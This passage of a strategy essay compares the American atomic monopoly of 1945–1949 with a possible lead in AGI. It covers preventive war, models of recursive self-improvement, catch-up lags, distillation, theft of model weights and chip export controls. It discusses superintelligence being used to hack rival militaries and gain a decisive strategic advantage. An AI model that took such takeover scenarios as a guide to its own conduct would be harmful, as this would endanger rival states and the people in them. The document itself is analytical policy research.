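American intelligence thought that within about 90 days the Soviet Union might overrun Western Europe, Scandinavia, most of Italy and Turkey, and much of the Middle East. The intelligence officers who made this forecast expected American atomic bombing to affect the Soviet campaigns, but they could not allow for it because they had not received details of its timing, scale or expected effects.

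Even if an atomic offensive had succeeded, the United States could easily have lost its main allies. Even without an atomic bomb, Soviet forces might have occupied Paris and Rome while the United States bombed Soviet cities. Freeing Paris and Rome would have meant invading Europe again. The United States would also have had to decide whether to drop atomic bombs on Soviet armies in friendly countries.

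### Would a threat have been enough?

An ultimatum demanding inspections, like the one in the Nacirema parable, would have been much cheaper than a war, if it had worked.

Early attempts to get diplomatic advantage from the bomb produced no clear success. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, went to a foreign ministers' conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and refused to give way, and the conference ended without agreement. Truman later claimed that he had forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but State Department historians found no record of one in the department's files. The troops did leave, but nobody can show that an atomic threat was the reason.

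The Berlin blockade is a better test. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western half of Berlin, which American, British and French troops held deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The American monopoly was in its third year, but it did not deter the Soviet Union from starting a blockade to force concessions from the United States.

The Western powers began to supply more than two million people by air. In July the United States also sent about sixty B-29s to Britain, and newspapers treated their arrival as an atomic warning. The deployment was largely a bluff, because none of these aircraft had been modified to carry an atomic bomb, and the bombs themselves stayed in the United States under civilian control.

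The blockade went on for another ten months, until Stalin lifted it on 12 May 1949. By then the airlift had survived the winter, a Western counter-blockade was hurting the Soviet zone, and the Western powers had agreed to another meeting of foreign ministers. These developments seem to explain the outcome better than the bombers, which had been in Britain since the previous summer.

The bomb may still have limited how far the Soviets went in the crisis. Soviet aircraft harassed the transport planes but did not try to shoot them down, which would have been an easy way to break the airlift. Stalin presumably wanted to avoid a war. It is hard to say how much of this was fear of atomic attack and how much was fear of fighting the United States at all, only three years after the Second World War.

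Berlin is an imperfect test because Washington never issued an explicit ultimatum. A clear threat to bomb Moscow might have reopened the roads in a week, or it might have started the war both sides were avoiding. But the demand over Berlin was modest. Stalin had only to restore an arrangement he had accepted until June, and anyone could see whether the trains were running. Giving up the bomb would have meant opening his most secret sites to foreigners and accepting permanent inferiority, and Washington might not have known whether he was cheating. The vague threat failed to get the roads reopened for ten months, which is some evidence that a clear one would have struggled to win this much larger concession.

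An ultimatum would also have risked revealing how small the American stockpile was. Few people knew its size, so other countries could fear it more than the number of bombs justified. If Stalin had refused in 1947, the United States would have had to back down or start a war with about a dozen bombs.

### The case that the monopoly could have been decisive

The timing partly supports the view that the arsenal was small because of a lack of effort. The government decided to develop a strong atomic striking force only at the end of 1947, and the armed services still had no approved joint war plan that autumn. Output then rose quickly, from 4 bombs in 1947 to 43 in 1948, 123 in 1949 and 264 in 1950.

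If the same growth had come two years earlier, the United States would have had 299 bombs in 1948 and 438 in 1949. Aircraft would not have been the main difficulty, because American factories had built nearly four thousand B-29s during the war and could easily have modified a few hundred. Harmon's committee said that its conclusions would need another look if the number of bombs changed much, so its finding about surrender may not apply to an arsenal of this size.

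But politicians could not have produced all of that growth by ordering it. The plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, had begun to deteriorate by 1946, and their operators shut down the oldest to preserve it. Part of the later increase came from designs that used scarce material more efficiently, which the United States did not test until the spring of 1948. A crash effort might have brought the tests forward and repaired the reactors sooner, but probably not by the full two years.

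A larger arsenal would have made surrender more likely and the Soviet advance into Europe harder to sustain, but it would not have helped the United States find the reactor in the Urals. An early build-up would therefore have had to be large enough to make the Soviet government surrender and let the victors search the country, and nobody knows how many bombs that would have taken. It would also have had to begin in 1945 or 1946, when the United States was demobilising and offering international control of atomic energy.

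This case also relies on American superiority having lasted beyond the first Soviet test in August 1949. According to the Department of Energy, the US stockpile grew from 841 weapons in 1952 to 1,169 in 1953 and 2,422 in 1955. Its total yield grew much faster, from about 4 million tons of TNT in 1949 to about 2,880 million in 1955, as hydrogen bombs entered the stockpile. Estimates of the Soviet arsenal in 1953 range from about 100 weapons to 400. The main Soviet long-range bomber at the time was a copy of the B-29, which could reach most of the United States only on a one-way flight.

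The United States was far more able to devastate the Soviet Union in 1953 than in 1947, but by then it had lost its monopoly and it was too late to prevent a Soviet bomb. An attack would have had to destroy the bombs the Soviet Union already had, and even a few surviving bombs could have destroyed London or Paris.

On the whole, the sceptics have the stronger argument about the monopoly as it existed. In 1946 and 1947 the United States had almost nothing to attack with. In 1949 it could have crippled important Soviet industries, but American officers did not expect this to end the war and did not know where the Soviet atomic programme was. The argument that the monopoly could have been decisive assumes a different policy, which would have had to start before most officials saw any need for it.

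### What this implies about restraint with AGI

If a government had no prospect of a quick victory with few losses, its restraint is little evidence that it opposed preventive war. An observer might start out thinking that a government is equally likely to be one that would never start a preventive war or one that would start one whenever it expected such a victory. Without that prospect, neither kind would have had a reason to attack, so learning that the government did not attack should barely change the observer's estimate.

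If the aggressive government had only a 10 per cent chance of seeing such an opening, the probability that the government is restrained rises from 50 per cent to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9), or about 53 per cent. If the chance was 90 per cent, that probability rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent. The evidence above suggests that 1945–1949 was closer to the 10 per cent case.

These are the chances as leaders saw them, because a government that wrongly thinks it could win easily and still holds back is showing restraint. Many Americans probably overestimated the arsenal, and those who did but still opposed a preventive war deserve more credit for it. Truman, however, had a report on the actual stockpile by April 1947, so his inaction after that is weaker evidence of scruples than it would be if he had believed he had hundreds of bombs.

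The early 1950s are somewhat better evidence, because the United States was much stronger then and still did not attack. But by then the Soviet Union had its own bombs and could still invade Western Europe, which may also explain why the United States held back.

By the same reasoning, the 1940s don't show that a leader in AGI would be too weak to stop its rivals. The American weakness came from slow plutonium production, short-range aircraft, poor intelligence and a large Soviet army next to America's allies. An AGI project might face none of these obstacles, or it might face worse ones.

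It might also face them only at first. A group that has just built AGI could be roughly where the United States was in early 1947, with a real breakthrough but very little it could do with it yet. If it left its rivals alone during that period, they would have little reason to assume it would keep doing so once it was stronger.

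## Would self-improvement make an AI lead grow?

An atomic bomb cannot design a better bomb, and doubling its stockpile would not have helped the United States build new bombs any faster. If AI can improve itself, a group with a slight lead might pull away from its rivals, and might soon outgrow the kind of weakness that the United States had in 1947.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine much cleverer than people could design still better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues dispute that this is certain. Improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If this happens fast enough, progress would slow down even if AI did all of the research.

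### How a fixed lag can become a bigger gap

Suppose two projects improve along the same curve, with the rival always L months behind. If the leader's capability at time t is C(t), the rival's is C(t − L), and the leader is ahead by a factor of C(t) ÷ C(t − L).

If capability doubles every d months and the rival is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival. With a four-month lag, the leader is twice as capable when the doubling time is four months and sixteen times as capable when it is one month. A shorter doubling time makes this ratio larger, but the ratio stays the same for as long as the doubling time does.

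For the ratio to grow, the growth rate itself has to rise. A simple curve with this property is C(t) = 1 ÷ (T − t), which shoots up to infinity at a date T. The ratio is then 1 + L ÷ (T − t). For a four-month lag it comes to:

| Months left before T | Leader's capability ÷ rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 9 |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so a curve like this could only describe a period of acceleration before some limit took over.

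The rival is four months behind in every row of the table, so self-improvement gives the leader no extra time in this model. The United States had a longer lead, since the Soviet Union took four years to match the Trinity test. But the AI leader may be able to do far more in four months than the United States could in four years.

Some of the model's assumptions favor the leader. One is that the rival never copies or steals the leader's work, though doing so would shorten the lag. Another is that there is no ceiling. If both projects were approaching the same maximum, the ratio would fall back towards 1. The model also assumes that the leader never slows down. If the leader spent two months of its four-month lead checking that its AI was safe, its lead would shrink to two months, and its advantage one month before T would be a factor of 3 instead of 5.

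Capability is also different from power. An AI that is five times as good at research does not give its owner five times as many soldiers or chips, and "five times as good" may not have a clear meaning.

### Bostrom's example

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom works through a case in which a six-month lead is enough. The case relies on a stage he calls the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, another summary from the online reading group, describes it as the level at which the AI itself provides most of the inputs to its further improvement.

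Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, when the AI begins to drive its own progress, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12. The rival started six months later, so it reaches the crossover in month 15. By then, the leader has had superintelligence for three months.

The nine months don't affect this result, because both projects have to go through them. The leader finishes before the rival's crossover whenever the lag is longer than the last stage. With a lag of two months, the rival would reach the crossover in month 11, a month before the leader finished. If the last stage took two years and the lead were six months, the rival would be eighteen months past its own crossover when the leader reached superintelligence.

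So the example depends mainly on how long the last stage takes, which nobody knows. Bostrom considers transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence that take anywhere from minutes to centuries. At the slow end, a six-month lead would hardly matter.

The argument does not require a sudden jump. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo disputes an objection close to Christiano's, that jumps in technology are very rare and that trade, theft and coalitions would keep any frontrunner in check. The exponential case above shows how Kokotajlo could be right. If capability doubles every month, growth is smooth, but a rival four months behind has only one-sixteenth of the leader's capability.

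Sixteen such rivals could together match the leader if their efforts added up, as they would for some kinds of work. Sixteen car factories make sixteen times as many cars as one, but sixteen average chess players working together do not play as well as a grandmaster.

### Could months be decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at twenty to thirty years of technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31 of its own.

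A lead of a few months is much harder to defend on these numbers. If military technology advances ten times as fast as usual, a lead of two or three years equals the twenty to thirty years that the coalition had, but a four-month lead equals only a little over three years. To turn a four-month lead into twenty years of progress, the leader would need a sixtyfold speed-up.

Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, because the leader might have substantially superhuman AI while its rival's AI was only about as good as a person. He suggests that the first superintelligences might be able to hack an older military and shut it down before their owner had deployed them widely.

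The comparison with the Gulf War leaves out the time it takes to turn a design into an army. The coalition had already built its stealth aircraft and guided bombs and trained people to use them. A laboratory with designs for something better would still have to manufacture it. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND Corporation report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, estimates that it takes two and a half to six and a half years to bring a chip factory into operation, and about one to five and a half years for a data centre. AI might shorten these times, and Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to multiply quickly, but ordinary factories would have to produce the first ones. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

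Aschenbrenner also wants the leader to be far enough ahead to use some of its lead on safety, perhaps by pausing for six months during the intelligence explosion. A leader only four months ahead could not pause that long without letting its rival overtake it. So a short lead might be decisive in a fast explosion, but it would leave little time for care, which writers who favour pivotal acts generally think the leader needs most.

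### What could slow the loop

An AI with a promising idea for AI research still has to test it, and these tests take a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10 per cent on the final training of its models. If good ideas become plentiful but chips do not, many ideas will have to wait to be tested. Building more data centres takes money and electricity, and in the United States it can also be stopped by local opposition, which ended at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

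AI may also be good at improving only some of what goes into a new model. If training one involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes the first a thousand times cheaper but leaves the second unchanged, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this imbalance to produce "growth spurts", which look like the start of an explosion until the part AI hasn't improved becomes the bottleneck.

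Better algorithms may need bigger computers too. Many past algorithmic improvements have helped mainly at large scale. If this continues, a leader whose AI suddenly invented much better algorithms would have to accumulate more chips before getting the full benefit.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the loop itself is new. In *Fund UberTool?*, he points out that tools have always helped people improve other tools, sometimes in a circle. This can produce a burst of rapid improvement, but such bursts usually run out quickly, and he counts at most three exceptions in human history. That is a good reason to expect most bursts to end quickly, but a weaker reason to dismiss AI, because the earlier tools needed people to do the thinking, and the claim about AI is that at some point it would not.

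*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) identifies a limit that more chips and researchers would not remove. An improvement in AI research feeds back into further research only once a successor model is ready to use, and designing, training and testing one takes time. The paper defines a reproduction number, R, as the strength of this feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next, and when R is below 1, the gain dies away.

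In Burtsev's model, a small gain can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however fast the research goes. If R is 2 and a cycle takes two months, a four-month lead allows two cycles, which could multiply the gain by up to four. If a cycle takes a year, the same lead could multiply it by at most about 1.26. When a lead is short, the time it takes to produce a new model could therefore matter as much as how capable the current one is.

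The model also allows a whole industry to accelerate when no single company could. Suppose, hypothetically, that two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and another 0.4 from each other's. Neither could keep accelerating alone, but together they reach 1.1 and can. If the leader stopped sharing to protect its lead, it would break the loop between them, and both would drop back to 0.7, so the leader would lose the acceleration too. Under these conditions, self-improvement would speed up both laboratories without making either one's lead grow.

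### How strong was the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, counting all the ways it helps find the next one, raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent.

In the toy model, a response of exactly 1 per cent gives exponential growth and a constant ratio between leader and rival. If the response is below 1 per cent, growth slows and the ratio shrinks towards 1. A response of 2 per cent gives the curve that shoots up at date T.

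Their estimate for real AI research goes roughly as follows.

1. The efficiency of AI algorithms has tripled each year, while the effort going into research has also roughly tripled. So it seems to take three times the effort to get three times the efficiency.
2. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale.
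3. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must make research about three times as productive again. This works out at about 15 per cent more research productivity per point.

They then compare this threshold with what AI seems to be contributing. Claude Opus 4.8, made by the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no help at the start of the period, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, so the true rate may be even lower. Reaching 15 per cent per point would have required about a tenfold gain in productivity.

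This is reasonable evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration over that period, but changing one assumption could reverse the conclusion. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort were still only tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent estimate. Research effort has probably grown faster recently as well, which would push the threshold back up. The 9 per cent figure is also an average over a period when AI's contribution was rising, so the latest models may contribute more than that per point.

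A second way to estimate AI's contribution is to look at spending. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows roughly how much it gains from having more of them. Older data suggest that raising a model's score by one point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of it. At 30 per cent, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI for the loop to sustain itself. At 15 per cent, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share.

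Spending of this kind is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart described on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026) shows the company's median researcher using almost no AI in February and roughly $600 worth a day by late August. These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, not how much faster they make discoveries, although a company would not normally keep paying for something useless.

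Anthropic has published figures closer to output. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about the debate they set off, says that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed its coding tool. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, report that each engineer now adds about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

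The last of these figures is the most interesting, because sceptics expect AI to be bad at choosing what to try next. But the company was assessing its own product, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since an AI can easily write more code than a task needs.

Two of the economists behind the 15 per cent threshold call their calibration "very loose" in a research note published by METR (2026), which assesses risks from advanced AI. They list many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a rapid and long acceleration. Their assessment seems about right. The loop exists and is getting stronger, but the best available estimate puts it below the level at which it would sustain itself.

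None of this is evidence that any one company is pulling away. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI is doing more of their research, and if it speeds them up equally, the lag between them stays the same. The capability gap would widen only if growth accelerated, as in the toy model, or if one company gained much more than the other from using AI in its research. However, Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress really did accelerate, even a small difference in technical skill could turn into a large difference in power.

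### Temporary and self-reinforcing leads

A leader might also turn a modest technical advantage into a lasting economic one. Sytsma calls this a "decisive economic advantage", a self-reinforcing lead that leaves the follower with no policy that could restore the balance. The advantage is one of wealth, so it differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. A very rich country can still be unable or unwilling to dominate others.

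Sytsma's model follows two blocs, a leader and a follower. The gap in technology shrinks as knowledge spreads, but grows as the leader learns from using its AI. The gap in deployment, meaning how widely each economy uses AI, shrinks as the follower catches up, but grows when better technology makes AI useful for more jobs. Even if each gap would close by 20 per cent a year on its own, the lead can still grow if the product of the gaps' effects on each other is larger than the product of the two closing rates. In one of his examples these effects are 0.9 each, which gives 0.81 against 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The leader pulls away in this example because it uses AI more and learns more from using it, even though no AI improves itself.

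Shortages of chips and data centres can stop self-improvement from widening an AI lead, because the leader cannot deploy AI that it has no hardware to run. But shortages can also protect the leader's position if it earns enough from its lead to build new capacity faster than the follower can.

Nobody knows the real values of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, with head starts of three months to two years. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within twenty years. In the rest, the lead was still growing after twenty years but averaged only about 30 per cent.

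These figures are shares of the assumptions Sytsma tried, not probabilities. He let the direct effect of the technology gap on its own growth vary from −0.30 to 0.50, with all values equally likely. A positive value means that a larger gap speeds its own growth, as in an intelligence explosion. More than 60 per cent of the runs therefore assumed a self-reinforcing lead from the outset and, unsurprisingly, many ended with one. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had a positive value. Leads in this model can grow without self-improvement, but they seldom become that large.

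A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but did not make the follower much less likely to catch up. When investment could respond quickly, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a two-year one, while the share in which the follower caught up stayed near 20 per cent. These results are a reason not to judge a lead mainly by its length. A lead of either length may last or fade, depending on how quickly knowledge spreads and whether the leader's advantages reinforce one another.

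Even with self-improvement, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, more than twice as long as the atomic monopoly lasted. The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can rely on it, so the real process could be slower. The model therefore offers little support for the idea that a leader could dominate the world economy within months, though it does not cover what a leader might do by hacking or force.

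Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich before trying to hold it back, for example by restricting its supply of chips. Without self-improvement, the strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases that would otherwise have reached one. With self-improvement, they prevented it in only about 12 per cent, although they worked more often when the follower acted sooner. In the 1940s, the argument for striking before it was too late applied to the United States, which had the bomb and expected to lose its monopoly. If self-improvement could widen an AI lead, the same argument would apply to the countries that were behind.

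## Would rivals catch up faster than the Soviet Union did?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. In 2026, most researchers who compared AI models found that the best downloadable models were four to ten months behind the best that American companies had released. If AGI spread that quickly, its first owner would have much less time to act than Truman had.

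The two lags measure different things, though. In 1947 the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, whereas an AI developer four months behind has roughly what the leader had four months earlier. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, call the strategic value of the bomb "binary" and that of AI continuous. Even one crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner, while a slightly better AI model usually gives its owner only a slight advantage. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception.

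### What shortened the Soviet lag, and what kept it long

Hiroshima proved that a bomb could work, so Stalin could commit a large part of the Soviet economy to building one. Within a week of the attack, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It described in general terms how the United States had separated uranium and made plutonium in reactors, though not how the weapons were designed. Soviet planners therefore knew which methods had succeeded. A Soviet publisher soon printed tens of thousands of copies in Russian.

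Spies supplied much of what the Smyth Report had left out. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, an American teenager, both told the Soviet Union about implosion, the technique of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives until it detonates. Having two independent sources helped because Soviet officials worried that the Americans might be feeding them false information. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the one that had destroyed Nagasaki.

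Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union are between one and two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Klaus Fuchs alone in November 1950, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* calls two years a conservative figure. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions about two years, but for all the scientists who passed secrets to Moscow. If these estimates are right, the US monopoly would have lasted five or six years without spying, which shortened it by 20 to 33 per cent.

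Nobody can check such figures directly, and Dean was speaking when Washington knew little about the inside of the Soviet programme. One indirect check is that Soviet scientists tested a lighter bomb of their own design in September 1951, two years after the copy. They might have finished it sooner without the work of copying, so two years is probably near the top of the plausible range. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes had identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, after seventy years.

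The Soviet Union had stolen designs for the bomb, but it still had to produce the plutonium. It started with very little uranium and had to open mines, many of them in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, and learn to purify uranium and graphite to an unusually high standard. Its first reactor for producing plutonium did not start up until June 1948, almost three years after Hiroshima. *Klaus Fuchs*, in the London Review of Books, notes that Soviet scientists built their bomb in no more time than the Western physicists who had started in early 1941. That was impressive for a country recovering from invasion. But if copying a known design took four years and inventing it took about four and a half, design can't have taken most of the time.

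The Soviet lag was mainly the time it took to build an industry. Better spying could not have shortened it much further unless the Soviet Union had also found more uranium.

### Six superpower races

Bostrom compares the lag for the atomic bomb with the lags for five other technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important. These include the ICBM, a missile that can reach another continent, and MIRV, which puts several warheads on one missile and sends each to a different target.

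| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Approximate lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 |
| ICBM | 1959 | 1960 | 4 |
| MIRV | 1970 | 1975 | 60 |

He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. For the fusion bomb, the length of the lag depends heavily on the choice of milestone. The Soviet Union tested a device that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb. It did not test a full two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955, which gives the 36 months in the table. The lag for AGI could similarly depend on how AGI is defined.

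The three shortest lags all involve rockets. Both countries had been developing large rockets for years, so the loser of each race was already close when the winner finished. The Soviet bomb programme was tiny in 1945. AI looks more like the rocket races, since several companies are already training similar models by similar methods. A rival's existing work is only a rough guide to how quickly it will catch up, because the Soviet Union had plenty of missiles in 1970 and still took five years to put multiple warheads on them.

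Bostrom's list of races probably makes catching up look easier than it is, because it includes only races that the slower side finished. It leaves out the race to land a person on the Moon, which the Soviet Union never finished. Bostrom expects some lag to remain however closely rivals watch each other, because a rival that chose a worse approach than the leader's may need many months to switch.

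### Four things that can spread

A rival in AI might learn from the leader that something is possible, or it might obtain the ideas behind it, the outputs of the leader's model, or the model itself. These help the rival by different amounts, and the leader has more control over some than others.

Rivals learn that a capability is possible as soon as the leader releases or demonstrates it. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. According to *How far behind are open models?*, R1 reached several of the same test scores 4.3 months after o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight developers took more than a year to match the previous big advance, GPT-4, and that R1 did not completely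 catch up.

The ideas behind a model spread through papers, conversations and people who change jobs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that skilled staff still move between leading laboratories and between countries. A leader can stop publishing, but its former employees will still know what they learned there. But a rival with the right idea still has to train a model, which takes chips and months of work.

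A rival can also train its own model to imitate the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The rival needs only an ordinary customer's access to the leader's model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories have made much of their progress this way, although several of them deny it. American companies have responded by hiding their models' intermediate reasoning, because it is especially useful to an imitator. A leader could stop distillation entirely by not letting outsiders use its model, but it would lose the revenue from selling access.

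### Stealing the model

A rival could catch up most completely by stealing the trained weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. A spy at Los Alamos could pass on a description of a bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to manufacture everything in it. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can run as many copies as their chips allow.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently keep out a powerful state that makes breaking in a priority. They cite a five-level scale of security on which only the top level would stop the best-resourced attackers. Observers generally place the companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would probably take much longer than a few months. AI might eventually improve the companies' defences, but it might help attackers just as much.

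Stealing a model's weights can therefore remove nearly all of a rival's lag, whereas atomic espionage removed at most a third of the Soviet Union's. A rival that steals the weights three weeks after the leader finishes training is three weeks behind, plus the time it needs to get the model running. But it may lack the skill to build a successor, and it will fall behind again unless it can improve the stolen model or keep stealing.

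The leader may also not know that a theft has happened. Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes how American investigators identified the Manhattan Project chemist Clarence Hiskey as a Soviet spy years before the public heard of Fuchs or Hall. Yet they did not identify Fuchs until he had been passing secrets for most of a decade.

### The lag in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the frontier had not been significantly better. This test is lenient because the open model only has to be plausibly as good. Requiring it to have a higher estimated score raises the average to six months. The four-month lag is slightly longer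 than Epoch's earlier estimate of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The average gap in Epoch's index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. So a four-month lag can mean a larger difference in ability than it sounds.

Hacking matters more than most skills to anyone thinking about stopping rivals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag behind the frontier of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The better of the two, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about twenty hours,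 it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

AISI's network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking. AISI also does not know whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large jump that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Four to seven months is how long others took to copy the previous generation.

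Other measurements give longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five areas and estimated in May that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The difference may be partly because testers run open models through outside companies that sometimes set them up badly, but the longer figure probably better reflects how the models compare on unfamiliar work.

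By October, the newest evidence on China's lag was mixed. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes a Bloomberg Intelligence report that put China's best model 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench test, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Tom's Hardware reported that the lag might grow to as much as nine months, from between three and six. The longer estimates seem more credible, because a percentage gap on one test cannot be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising, and only three of the top fifteen models on LiveBench were Chinese.

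All of these figures compare open-weight or Chinese models with the leading American models, but the leader's nearest rival is usually another American company. In Epoch's table, the best released models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in April 2026 have estimated scores within about three points of one another, with overlapping margins of error. An American company with a four-month lead over DeepSeek might therefore have no measurable lead over an American competitor.

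### Do chips play the part of plutonium?

The Soviet lag was long because plutonium was hard to make. If advanced chips are as indispensable and as hard to get, a leader could hold rivals back even after they knew how to build AGI.

Before the present AI boom, a reader of the Nacirema parable argued that AGI would need no rare material that governments could control, and that software is trivial to copy. The parable's author replied that AGI would need enormous computing power, and that a single factory for advanced chips cost more than the Manhattan Project. The reader thought the first AGI might not need a project of that size. The author answered that the race would then be even faster and less stable than the nuclear one.

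Training the best models takes vast numbers of chips. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks nuclear-style controls may suit AI if it is dangerous, takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor.

Horowitz and Kahn do not think chips are a good enough point of control. They acknowledge that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and that Nvidia dominates chip design. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can do more with the same hardware. Horowitz and Kahn expect export controls to provide "a window of time" but not to stop the technology from spreading.

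The point about algorithms is the strongest of these. Better design can reduce the plutonium needed for each bomb but cannot eliminate it. In Epoch's data, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 about five and a half months after GPT-5's release, with roughly one-eleventh of the training computation. Epoch labels its computation figure for GPT-5 speculative, and distillation may account for some of the saving. But even if Kimi K2.5 used a third or half as much computation as GPT-5, the hardware needed to reach a given level would be falling quickly, and more groups could afford it each year.

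Export controls seem to slow Chinese AI companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases as a result, and some of the region's data centres have more capacity than they can rent out. DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The Business Times reports that the recent gains of Chinese models raise questions about how useful the controls are. Both accounts fit the view that the controls lengthen the lag by some months but don't make it permanent.

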